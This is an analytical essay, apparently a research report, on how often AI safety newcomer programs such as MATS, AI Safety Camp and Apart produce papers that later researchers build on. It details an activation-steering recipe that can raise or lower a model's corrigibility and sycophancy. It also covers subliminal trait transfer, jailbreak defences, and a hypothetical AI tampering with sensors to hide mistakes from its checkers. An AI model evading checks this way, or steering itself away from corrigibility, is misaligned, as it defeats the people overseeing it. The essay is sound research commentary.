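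The events are easy to enter. *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes one local site of a larger Apart hackathon, where 33 people turned up on the first day and 25 submitted a report, though most had never done AI safety research. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, only two had published any. Attendance was probably more reliable than usual because people came in person. Across all its events, Apart has about ten participants for every report. Teams are much smaller than that, so either many people sign up and never submit anything, or Apart counts participants differently from report authors.

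Dividing 22 publications by 485 reports gives 4.5%, which slightly understates the rate because the newest reports hadn't had time to become papers. In an earlier funding proposal, Apart Research counted more than 200 projects from 2022 and 2023. Even if all 22 publications came from those, the rate would be at most 11%. The proposal also mentions an event on how systems of several AI agents can fail, which had 21 submissions and led to two NeurIPS workshop papers. That is just under 10%, and Apart presumably chose it as a good example. The overall rate is probably between 5% and 10%.

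The count of publications may be out of date. Apart Research gave a total of 22 after 42 hackathons and the same total after 55 events. It probably hadn't updated the number, though perhaps no new papers came out in between. With the earlier count, it noted that two of the papers had won oral presentations at ICLR 2025, another leading conference. It later described all 22 as "at top AI conferences", which may include workshops held alongside them.

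A low conversion rate matters less for a hackathon than for a three-month program, because Apart uses the weekend partly to see what people can do and then offers some of them more support. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* describes a next stage that starts with about two weeks of turning the submission into something worth sharing, followed by an optional four weeks on a research proposal. People who go further can become fellows. There is roughly one publication for every five fellows, which is a respectable rate if they work in teams. With four people to a team, 105 fellows would make about 26 teams, most of which would have published.

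Apart Research argues that the people it supports would be less likely to turn a hackathon project into a paper for a top venue without its help. This is surely true for many of them, since they start with so little experience. It also means that the 22 papers result largely from work done in the months after the hackathon. The other 460 or so reports are weekend experiments, and most were probably useful mainly to the people who wrote them.

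### Why the rates differ

The programs differ in too many ways for the paper counts to show which difference matters most.

| Program | Time per newcomer | Who leads | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp 10 | 10 or more hours a week for three months | Anyone with an acceptable plan | People the lead picks |
| SPAR | 5–20 hours a week for three months | Mentors, often at late doctoral level | People the mentor picks |
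| Dovetail | About 250 hours in three months | One organizer for all four projects | 3 of 14 applicants, plus one earlier participant |
| Apart hackathons | A weekend, longer for some | The participants | Almost anyone |

The field clearly matters at Dovetail. At the tenth camp, too, the only paper from three agent foundations projects was the one Demski was already writing. But the field can't explain the camp's low overall rate. About a dozen of its projects ran experiments on AI models, work that is supposed to fit into three months, and only two had a paper by September.

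Extra hours don't guarantee a paper either. Dovetail's fellows worked about twice as long as someone doing the minimum at AI Safety Camp. Continuing after the official end seems to matter more, as with the extension at MATS. Some participants in the Summer of Open AI Research, which the research group EleutherAI also opened to beginners, kept working for months after it ended. This led to at least four workshop papers, which were the first publications for most of the people involved.

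The lead probably has a large influence on who continues. At the ninth camp, two teams wrote two papers each, which made up all four of the finished papers on the list. The sample is small, but we would expect this result if a few leads were determined to publish and most weren't. AI Safety Camp accepts leads with little reputation and asks them to take an active part in the project to make up for their inexperience. Linsefors described this as a way to grow without competing for famous mentors. It also means that a newcomer's chance of producing a paper depends heavily on a lead they may never have heard of.

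Selection probably accounts for much of the gap between these programs and MATS. Linsefors accepted that the camp's participants are less talented on average, but argued that this was intentional, because MATS can't identify everyone worth training and somebody should give the others a chance. Some people attend the camp and later get into MATS, and what they publish there counts toward MATS's totals.

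## Which newcomers' findings have later researchers built on?

Later researchers have built on at least three findings from programs for newcomers. In 2023, MATS fellows helped develop a way to steer a language model by changing its internal activity and a way to split that activity into parts that a person can understand. The third finding, subliminal learning, came from the Anthropic Fellows Program.

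In each case, the paper or the program names fellows who did central work. That doesn't prove they were newcomers, because some people have already done research when they join a program. Nor does a large amount of later work prove that a finding was important. Researchers have published well over a hundred studies on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting up a model's activity, but a leading team that put a lot of work into them has since made them a lower priority.

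### Steering Llama 2

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer before it predicts what comes next. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, changed a model's behavior by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. The recipe has four steps:

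1. Take a multiple-choice question with two answers, one that shows some behavior and one that shows its opposite.
2. Run the model on the question once with each answer letter attached, and record the activations at that letter in a chosen layer.
3. Subtract one set of activations from the other, and average the differences over hundreds of questions. The peculiarities of each question mostly cancel out, which leaves a *steering vector* for the behavior.
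4. While the model writes a reply, add the vector to its activations at every token after the user's prompt. Multiply the vector by a larger number for a stronger effect, or by a negative one for the opposite effect.

One of the vectors was for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When a user suggested eating only dessert for every meal, adding this vector to Llama 2 produced a reply that called the plan a great idea, while subtracting it produced a warning about sugar and fat.

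The team made steering vectors for seven behaviors and tested each on 50 new questions. The largest effect was on corrigibility, which here means letting people change the model. Without steering, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat gave the corrigible answers an average probability of 57%. Adding the vector raised this to 83%, and subtracting it lowered it to 45%. Steering had mostly small side effects on a general knowledge test, where the average probability of a correct answer was 63% without it and between 57% and 65% with it, depending on the vector.

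Sycophancy was harder to steer. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the same model's multiple-choice score from 63% to 60%, when it should have raised it. The vector did make the smaller 7-billion-parameter model's free-form answers more sycophantic, but only from 0.58 to 1.26 on a ten-point scale.

The project grew out of a much smaller experiment. Nina Panickssery was a software engineer at Stripe before joining MATS in summer 2023, with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as mentor. In late July Panickssery published *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, a forum post about a single vector computed from 5,000 pairs of texts in a public Anthropic dataset. Subtracting the vector made a base Llama 2 model more truthful on a test of common misconceptions. The post ended with four next steps: try a chat model, try a larger model, study what the vectors represent, and improve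 the data. Panickssery took the first step less than two weeks later in *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, and the December paper covered all four.

Each of these steps was small and had an obvious end, but the project as a whole was looser than a typical scoped project because Panickssery chose each step based on whether the last experiment had worked.

It is unclear who first suggested the question, but the newcomers could build on a similar method that Alex Turner and colleagues had published earlier in 2023. Turner's group had used one pair of prompts instead of hundreds, tested the method only on an older model, and got unreliable results. Turner gave Panickssery feedback and ideas, became a co-author, and wrote the forum summary of the paper in January 2024. Still, MATS credits four of the six authors as fellows, so newcomers made up most of the team.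 According to MATS's *Nina Panickssery*, the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a major conference on language processing. Panickssery went on to work at Anthropic and to mentor newcomers at SPAR and MATS.

Other researchers have extended the method and compared new approaches with it. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applied the method and the refusal questions to three sizes of Llama 2, including the 70-billion-parameter version, which the first team hadn't tested. By 2026 some researchers treated the method as the normal way to reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* calls it "the standard mitigation" and compares it with ready-made vectors for sceptical personas. Those vectors reduced sycophancy less, but the model stayed accurate when the user was right, whereas the standard method made it less accurate in those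 cases.

The first of these later papers needed the original's recipe and data, and the second needed the original as a comparison. The second also exposed a weakness in the original, which is a normal part of building on a finding.

### Subliminal learning

In an experiment from the Anthropic Fellows Program, a student model picked up a preference for owls from number sequences that a teacher model had written. Anthropic names Alex Cloud and Minh Le as the fellows on the project, with Samuel Marks and Owain Evans among the mentors. Anthropic's mentors pitch the project ideas, so one of them may have suggested the starting question, though the fellows could change it.

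This is the weakest of the three cases as evidence about newcomers. Anthropic said the program was meant to support people "in their first forays into safety research" whatever their earlier experience, but that doesn't show that these two fellows were new to the field.

The fellows' team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download. Later in 2025, Schrodi and colleagues extended the result by reproducing it in Gemma 3, another downloadable model.

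*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gave a narrower interpretation of the effect. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing a model's original weights and training a small set of extra ones. If the effect comes from LoRA, as the title claims, it is less of a danger for models that companies train in other ways. The original finding was strongest in OpenAI's models, but the explanation is harder to check there because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The follow-up study therefore concentrated on downloadable models.

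A finding still counts as built on when later researchers narrow it in this way. Without the fellows' experiment, nobody would have known, at least for a while, that there was an effect to explain.

Two other projects by fellows at Anthropic have uses that a citation search could miss. In one, a fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks from only a handful of examples. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The company describes this work as a key component of the safeguards it deployed at its ASL-3 safety level. In the other, fellows released software that traces some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer, and outside researchers can run it on their own questions. Both accounts come from the company that ran the program, which had every reason to pick good examples, but a safeguard in a deployed product is a very direct use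 of research.

### Sparse autoencoders

Neural networks are hard to understand partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, called *superposition*, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it assigns each concept to a direction that runs across many neurons. Finding these directions would let researchers read the network concept by concept.

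A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns a long list of candidate directions, called features, and is trained to rebuild the first network's activations by adding up a few of them. It approximates the activations x as c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, where the f's are the features and the c's are how strongly each one is active. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total size of the c's. The second penalty pushes most of the c's to zero, so only a few features are active on any given token.

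In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in two small language models. One feature responded only to apostrophes, and removing it made the model less likely to put an "s" next. To measure the interpretability of many features, they asked GPT-4 to describe what activated each one, then had another model use the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. They rated a feature as more interpretable when the predictions were more accurate.

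By this measure, sparse autoencoder features beat those from several older methods, but mainly in the early layers. By the fifth of the six layers they were about level with the best alternative, and in the last they showed almost no improvement. The autoencoder's reconstructions also lost a lot of information. When the team substituted them for one layer's activations, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

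Lee Sharkey and two colleagues had already shown in an interim report that the method could recover known features. That report motivated the new project, and Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, became a co-author. Three people shared the lead authorship, and MATS credits one of them, Hoagy Cunningham, as a fellow. According to the acknowledgements, the program "greatly helped" Cunningham. So a newcomers' program contributed to a team effort, but the question came from an experienced researcher. A beginner could afford the experiments, since one training run took less than an hour on a single GPU.

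Many researchers then built on the method. Some applied it to much larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) had reviewed 138 studies, on topics ranging from search engines to grammar.

A team at Anthropic independently developed the same approach as the 2023 paper and published its own demonstration soon afterwards, and later papers usually cite the two together. If Cunningham's team had never started, most of the 138 studies would probably still exist and cite only Anthropic. The *counterfactual effect* of the newcomers' project, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is therefore much smaller than the amount of work that followed.

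### When researchers tried to use them

For the first year and a half, most studies judged sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations and how readable their features looked. Neither measure shows whether sparse autoencoders help people do practical tasks, which two related groups tested directly in 2025.

One test of sparse autoencoders came from MATS itself, where Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels worked in a group led by Neel Nanda, who is also on Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), they and three co-authors looked at *probing*, which means training a simple classifier to read some fact off a model's activations. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had been on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they picked the best ordinary probe, then checked whether adding probes based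 on sparse autoencoders to the options improved the result. They made the tasks harder in four ways: with few examples, lopsided classes, wrong labels, or test data from a different source. The autoencoders gave no advantage under any of these conditions.

The comparison depended heavily on how hard the researchers worked on the alternatives. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe an experiment in which probes based on sparse autoencoders combined information from every token in a text. These probes won on 19.6% of the tasks, up from 2.2%, when the ordinary probes used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could use every token too, the autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and Engels wrote that the same thing had happened repeatedly during the project, and that it was discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!"

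The other test came from DeepMind. On March 26, 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on an attempt to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks that the detector hadn't seen. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, was nearly perfect. A probe that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about twenty features fitted them well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

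The DeepMind team decided to put less effort into basic research on sparse autoencoders, at least for a while, and guessed that the field had invested too much in them. The team kept autoencoders as one tool among others. They had helped with one practical task, noticing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

These two results aren't fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. But the DeepMind team also pointed to other papers with weak results, on removing knowledge from a model and on steering it. The MATS paper was one of the team's reasons for changing direction, so it is a clear example of a null result from a newcomers' program affecting what a research group did next, even if the group and the program shared a mentor.

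A commenter on the MATS post objected that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might do worse than an ordinary probe in this comparison. Kantamneni and Engels had used the same layer of the model for every task, and some concepts may not appear as a few clean features in that layer, or in any. An ordinary probe can make up for this by combining hundreds of weak signals. The objection seems right, but the results still count against using sparse autoencoders to detect something researchers can already name and have labeled examples of. They are much weaker evidence against using them when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

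*Position*, a paper for ICML 2026 by Peng, Movva and colleagues, makes this distinction its main argument for the method. It argues that the method may be weak for acting on known concepts but is especially good at discovering unknown ones. That would explain why DeepMind found it useful for spotting a problem nobody had been looking for.

### Do the features mean anything?

It is also hard to know whether a discovered feature is something the model really uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features and checked how many of them an autoencoder could find. In the more realistic version of the test, three of the four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth found 43%. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, so reconstruction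 quality, the usual measure, would not have revealed how many features they missed.

The team then deliberately weakened autoencoders trained on real language models, by fixing part of each one at random values or keeping that part close to them. The weakened autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones on the standard tests.

| Test | Normal training | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
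| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing for known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A good score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that ordinary sparse autoencoders have found the model's own concepts, and much of the earlier enthusiasm relied on such scores. The autoencoders may still be learning something.

Companies and researchers still use the method. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported experimenting with sparse autoencoder features, among other methods, to investigate the model's behavior. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of how Anthropic examined its later Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses sparse features to audit models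 against a reference panel. The method is most likely to help with work like auditing, because an auditor often doesn't know in advance what is wrong with a model.

### Built on, but did it matter?

Sparse autoencoders are as clear an example as any of a newcomers' finding that later researchers have built on. Hundreds of people have trained, modified, or criticized them. Whether they turned out to matter depends on what one hoped to get from them.

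Cunningham and colleagues hoped for a step toward a complete list of a model's features, which could guarantee that the model won't deceive anyone. Three years later such a list looks no closer, and the DeepMind team doubts that a true set of features even exists. A more modest hope was that autoencoders would be better tools for everyday jobs such as detecting harmful requests, but methods that need less compute have mostly outperformed them. In one comparison that Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyzed, researchers tried to control which language a model answered in. Steering with autoencoder features scored 42.3, while steering with a plain average difference in activations scored 84.5, though the two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. The average-difference method is essentially the one from the Llama 2 project, so one newcomers' method did much better than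 the other at this task.

This work has left researchers with a useful tool for exploring models and datasets, and a better understanding of why the bigger hopes failed. These results have some value, but less than a reader would guess from the number of follow-up papers.

The more researchers build on a disappointing finding, the more time they can waste. If the average study took one person three months, which is only a guess, the 138 studies took almost 35 person-years. Some of that time would have gone to better projects if the 2025 tests had come first. The newcomers are hardly to blame, since their paper reported its weak results in later layers and the information lost in reconstruction, and people with far more experience decided to put so much work into following it up.

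The amount of follow-up work may overstate outsiders' interest in the topic. MATS fellows helped start this line of research, and many of the people who continued it were also fellows. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, with three fellows among the authors, argued that sparse autoencoders don't find a complete set of basic features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, with two fellows, introduced Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of detail. The DeepMind team called that version an optimistic sign, though it was one of the three designs that later found fewer than a tenth of the known features. Nanda is an author of both papers, and when one mentor supervises a series of projects on the same tool, each is likely to build on the last.

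### What the successes have in common

The three findings have some similarities. Each MATS project extended a method that an experienced researcher had recently tried, and that researcher joined the team. The experiments needed little computing power. Panickssery's team could compute a steering vector in under five minutes on a single graphics chip, and anyone can repeat the owl experiment with a small downloadable model. Both MATS teams put their code online. All three projects also produced a procedure that other researchers could run on a different model, which makes a follow-up much easier than an isolated measurement would.

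These three cases don't support advice for newcomers, because they were chosen for having succeeded. Plenty of forgotten projects probably also had an experienced mentor, a cheap experiment and public code. Finding out whether these things help would require comparing successes with failures.

The same problem makes it impossible to calculate a success rate. Two of the findings have MATS fellows among their authors, and MATS has reported more than 215 publications. So at least about 1% of those publications have been built on, but the share could be 5% or 50%. Anthropic's short list doesn't give a rate either. It names six pieces of work from a program that has had over 200 fellows, more than 65% of whom have published, according to Anthropic. The rest of their published work may be nearly as useful as the six, or hardly anyone may have used it.

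### What a fair sample would take

Estimating how often others use newcomers' findings would require a complete list of projects, including those that never led to a paper. MATS's public list of papers leaves those out. AI Safety Camp's record of its tenth edition includes every project, but 27 projects from a single round are too few. Someone would have to combine several such lists, draw projects at random, and allow two or three years for others to use the results.

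For each project with a paper, a reader would then look up the later works that cite it and read the citing passages to see whether each work builds on the project or only mentions it. Two people should judge each passage separately, since the difference is often unclear. They should also record who did the later work, so that a fellow's own follow-up or another project by the same mentor doesn't count as outside use.

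*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues) has 331 citations on MATS's site, and *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues) has 53. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) had none when MATS last updated the page. For highly cited papers, reading a random sample of twenty citations per paper, rather than all of them, would usually be enough to show whether later researchers used the work. If one citation in ten reflects real use, a sample of twenty has an 88% chance of including at least one that does.

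If 100 projects led to perhaps 60 papers, there would be at most 1,200 passages to read. Two readers who each spent five minutes on every passage would need about 200 hours in total. If they found that others had built on ten of the 100 projects, the true rate would probably lie between 5% and 18%. That estimate is imprecise but far more informative than three success stories.

The readers would still miss some uses. The conference version of the sparse autoencoder paper lists its authors in a different order (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), so a search for the original first author misses many of its citations. Uses inside companies are even harder to trace. To find uses of the unpublished projects, the readers would have to search code repositories and ask mentors, who have their own reasons to remember the successes.

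MATS, AI Safety Camp and Apart Research publish totals, lists of outputs and selected examples, but no figures from a sample like this. It is less clear whether a funder or an independent researcher has traced a random sample. The programs could make such tracing much easier by publishing the full list of projects for each round, including the ones that came to nothing.

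## Does making a project doable for a beginner make it less valuable?

Making a project doable for a beginner sometimes makes it less valuable, but less often than critics of scoped projects suggest. Cutting a project down does harm when it removes the difficulty that made the question important, though most newcomers would probably make no progress on that difficulty anyway. A fixed end date pushes people toward safe work, but a program can offset much of that pressure by letting them try a risky idea for a few weeks and then switch. AI agents are a newer and perhaps bigger problem, because they are getting good at the kind of well-specified task that programs give to beginners.

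### Why people end up on easy problems

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published an account of how the field drifts toward easy problems. Wentworth called this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The account starts with two invented newcomers, Alice and Bob, who join a program such as MATS or AI Safety Camp right after finishing computer science degrees.

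1. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when a false answer would look just as good to its trainers. Bob works on debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot their mistakes.
2. A few months later, Alice understands why the problem is hard and sees that she is getting nowhere. She moves to policy work. Bob has a small but tangible result.
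3. Funders can see that Bob is making progress on something. They can't easily see whether it will ever help anyone control a powerful AI system, so they reward what they can see.
4. The same thing happens to many other newcomers, and most of the people who stay are working on problems like Bob's.

Nobody in this story has to be lazy or dishonest. Wentworth also accepted that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, since the selection would happen either way. So the story shows that a topic can attract many people without being important, but not that Bob's work is useless.

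Wentworth thought that newcomers also avoid hard problems before any funder gets involved. A third character, Carol, notices that an AI system able to tamper with its sensors could hide its mistakes from everyone checking it. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to start, and within seconds goes back to something easier. She comes up with her reasons afterwards, and if someone argues her out of one, she will find another.

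This part is hard to test, because any defense of an easier project can count as one of Carol's excuses. But someone who teaches people how to think, and sometimes tries to bring students to the wall on purpose, said that they usually go quiet when they hit it rather than make excuses, and that this seems to be when they start thinking.

The part about funders has better support, because people who disagree about the programs evidently agree that short funding favors quick results. One researcher in the discussion had given up chasing papers, was much happier for it, and would have done so sooner without short grants that required visible progress. The same researcher still thought one good paper was worth having as proof of ability. A defender of MATS agreed that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted to fund some of them for a year or two while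 they explored.

Wentworth mainly attributed this to recruitment. Many of the newcomers had come from student clubs, and Wentworth thought that ordinary science and engineering undergraduates lacked the technical background to see how to approach the hard problems, which would take roughly the level of a physics postdoc. This doesn't describe MATS very well. According to a reply from the program's perspective, undergraduates made up only about 20% of fellows over roughly four rounds, and about half of the people MATS accepts tend to be working professionals.

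Akash and Thomas Larsen (2022) give a gentler warning in *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*. One trap is to start a project of three months or more without a clear idea of how the result would help, so that learning machine learning or replicating a paper becomes the goal. Another is to work on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding why it would be useful for alignment as a whole, which makes it hard to tell what a good solution would have to do.

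Most newcomers in programs start in that second position because the mentor supplies the question. Akash and Larsen suggested trying to solve the entire alignment problem as an exercise, by proposing a solution, finding out how it fails, patching it and repeating. The solutions will probably be bad, but the newcomer learns which obstacles keep coming up. A newcomer could easily spend a few afternoons on this in the first week of a scoped project.

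One commenter doubted that newcomers should avoid indirect goals, noting that many researchers who made important contributions had first spent years on a doctorate. The commenter added that because alignment is unsolved, nobody knows what kind of preparation leads to a solution.

### The case for smaller problems

In *Part 2*, Loppukilpailija, a LessWrong user who had just started an alignment program, described the effect of hearing such warnings for years. The user had come to believe that real researchers work things out from nothing, that predictable projects avoid the hard problems, that one should begin with the hardest part, and that experiments won't be enough. In practice, this had led to "doing nothing or something just tangentially related".

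Together, these ideas discourage most of what researchers normally do, which is to read earlier work, choose a project they can finish, learn from experiments and solve a simplified version of the problem first. Loppukilpailija then saw that alignment researchers relied heavily on earlier results and data, and that this seemed to be going quite well.

This is one person's experience, and the user said that these were bad interpretations of other people's arguments. But it suggests a risk that Wentworth's example leaves out. A real newcomer who tries to align a superintelligence from scratch may gain nothing, not even the correct understanding of a hard problem that Alice gets.

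Simplified problems are probably the best argument for scoping projects to suit beginners. Suppose a newcomer wants to find out what a language model is hiding. This is nearly hopeless with an ordinary model, because nobody knows the right answer and so the newcomer can't tell when a method works. If the newcomer instead trains a small model to keep a password secret, they can check whether a method recovers the password, and they can finish the project on time.

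The value of a simplified project depends on whether its method could still work once the difficulty that was removed is put back. If the method works only because the newcomer knows that the secret is one word long, it will be useless on a real model. If it finds hidden information without relying on such hints, somebody can try it on a harder case next. Wentworth proposed a similar test in reply to a critic, asking whether the work would still be relevant after people had solved the rest of the problem and several unpredictable things had changed. A beginner would find that hard to answer, but a mentor should be able to attempt an answer before the project starts.

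It is also unclear whether anyone knows which problems are the hard ones. Theorists have written several conflicting lists of the core difficulties, so a newcomer who commits to one could spend years on something irrelevant. One commenter guessed that this kind of stubbornness had harmed the field about as much as streetlighting, citing the large share of effort that once went into decision theory. Another objected to the story of Alice and Bob itself, because nobody has proved that debate can't work or that Alice was right to give up when she did. She may have stopped at the first apparent obstacle.

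### Does a field need only a few hits?

Another reply to Wentworth was that most work in any field is bad, and that a few successes can make up for the rest. Wentworth agreed that most work is bad, but thought that in alignment the bad work spread best.

The critic replied that a field can make great progress even when its most popular papers are the wrong ones, and gave language models as an example. For years, academics had little interest in making models bigger because the idea wasn't novel. Many disliked GPT-2, and almost nobody noticed an important early paper on how performance improves with scale. The two agreed that interpretability was relatively healthy. Wentworth thought that 90% of it was bad but that the better work had a fair chance of spreading. That judgment looks somewhat generous, given how long researchers kept extending sparse autoencoders before testing them on practical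 tasks.

The same defense came up in a discussion of six papers from an early round of the Anthropic Fellows Program. A critic argued that two of the six were not about AI safety. A defender thought that only one was clearly off topic and that another was useful both for safety and for building more capable models. Neither paper bothered the defender, who reasoned that a few successful projects produce most of the value of research and that projects often end up on a different topic than planned.

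The argument that a few big successes will make up for the rest is a good defense of a risky project that failed. It doesn't help a project that could only have produced a small result, because that project had no chance of being one of the big successes. A program therefore can't easily use this argument for a project it also defends as sure to finish.

Making a project doable for a beginner could make it less valuable only if modest projects sometimes turn into something much bigger, and some do. The work on steering Llama 2 began as a forum post about a single vector. Five of the 45 papers that MATS lists from its older cohorts have half of the citations, though all 45 came from programs with an end date. Scoping a project makes it easier to predict whether a newcomer will finish it, but whether anyone will use the result still seems very uncertain.

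### What an end date rules out

In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Steiner criticized the camp's fixed length, which pushes people toward low-variance projects, whose possible outcomes don't differ much. The participants Steiner interviewed had chosen projects that excited them. But they acknowledged that the camp wasn't long, and that they had been less ambitious than they could have been because they wanted to produce something they could be proud of.

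More time might help, but more supervision might not help much, since mentors also have ideas that take an unpredictable amount of time. The camp's coordinator expected that editions on neglected areas of research, where the value of the results varies more, would need more weeks or more hours per week. Steiner imagined a range of programs between the camp and a research lab, and noted that it is easier to match the project length of MIRI, an institute known for its theoretical work, than its selection of people.

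How much the field loses when a newcomer picks a safe project depends on the odds and on who bears the risk. In an invented example, a newcomer has 500 hours. A safe project would take 400 of them and always produce a small result worth one unit to the field, where a unit could be a month of another researcher's time. A risky project would take all 500 hours, with a 5% chance of a large result worth 50 units and a 95% chance of nothing.

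The long shot is worth 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units on average, so the field should prefer it. If the large result were worth less than 20 units, the field should prefer the safe project.

The field can also tolerate the failures. If 100 newcomers tried 100 unrelated long shots, about five would succeed, for a total of 250 units, compared with 100 units from safe projects. The chance that all 100 would fail is less than 1%. A single program faces a greater risk, because with 27 such projects, as many as the tenth AI Safety Camp had, the chance that all would fail is about one in four. If they all did, the organizers would have to ask donors for more money.

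The newcomer gets only one try. Suppose the chance of getting another research position is 10% with no result, 40% with a small result, and 95% with a large one. A long shot with a 5% chance of a large result, and otherwise no result, then leads to a position only about 14% of the time (0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 10%). Newcomers who want to stay in the field are therefore better off with the safe project, even if they know that the long shot is better for everybody else.

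A bigger reward for success wouldn't change the newcomer's choice, because even a guaranteed job afterward would raise the 14% by less than half a point. The choice would change if employers and funders treated a careful failure almost as well as a small success.

The newcomer can also combine the two projects by spending the first 100 hours looking for a reason why the long shot can't work, while keeping the safe project ready. Suppose this check exposes 80% of the doomed ideas and never rejects a good one. The newcomer then has a 76% chance of switching in time and finishing the safe project, a 19% chance of carrying on and failing, and the same 5% chance of a large result.

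| Plan | Average value to the field | Newcomer's chance of another position |
|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 1.0 | 40% |
| Long shot | 2.5 | 14% |
| Long shot for 100 hours, then switch if it looks doomed | 3.3 | 37% |

The combined plan is best for the field and has almost no downside for the newcomer. It requires a mentor willing to drop an idea in week three, a program that doesn't hold people to their original proposal, and 500 hours. Someone with only the hundred hours of a typical camp project would have none left after the check.

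The weakest assumption is that 100 hours are enough to expose most bad ideas. This is often realistic in experimental work, where it is reasonable to abandon an effect that doesn't show up at all in a quick test with a small model. It is mostly unrealistic in theoretical work. Dovetail's fellows had no papers after three months largely because they were still getting up to speed, so they would have learned little about their ideas from a check at 100 hours.

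One researcher who has worked at MIRI suggested paying newcomers for one to four years of open-ended investigation, but admitted this would be expensive. The researcher had also advised about ten people to take an ordinary job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch. It was unclear whether this had worked for anyone, except perhaps a few who ended up at MIRI.

The 5% is also doubtful. If a beginner's real chance is 1%, the long shot is worth only half a unit on average, and the safe project is better for the field too. Wentworth's view of recruitment implies that the typical newcomer's chance is very low, which is why Wentworth wanted different people in the field, not just harder projects for the same people. But Wentworth also thought that results like Bob's were worth roughly nothing, and if so, the long shot is better even at 1%.

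Wentworth and the defenders of scoped projects disagree mainly about how much a small result is worth and how likely a newcomer is to get a big one. Neither side has measured these. Wentworth's evidence that physicists do better came from personal experience, including at ILIAD, a theory conference. A commenter reasonably asked whether anyone had checked if the physicists make real progress or just spend longer looking at the problem.

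### When an AI agent could do the project

If a mentor can specify a task well enough for a beginner, an AI agent may be able to do it too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Many newcomers on scoped projects also do well-defined tasks under someone's direction.

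The evaluation organization METR measures AI progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

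A newcomer's project takes from about 100 hours at a part-time camp to 500 over a full-time summer, but a skilled person would need fewer. In the argument over AI Safety Camp, a team of beginners spent a third to two thirds more time on a report than their critic did on a comparable one. At that ratio, 100 newcomer hours equal 60 to 75 skilled hours, and 500 equal 300 to 375. If the trend continued, the time horizon would reach the shorter project in four or five months and the longer one in a little over a year.

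That comparison is probably too favorable to the agents. A model that succeeds half the time is useful only if someone can easily tell which attempts succeeded, and the 27 hours apply only to tasks with checkable answers. Real work is also messier. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed at about three quarters of the complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

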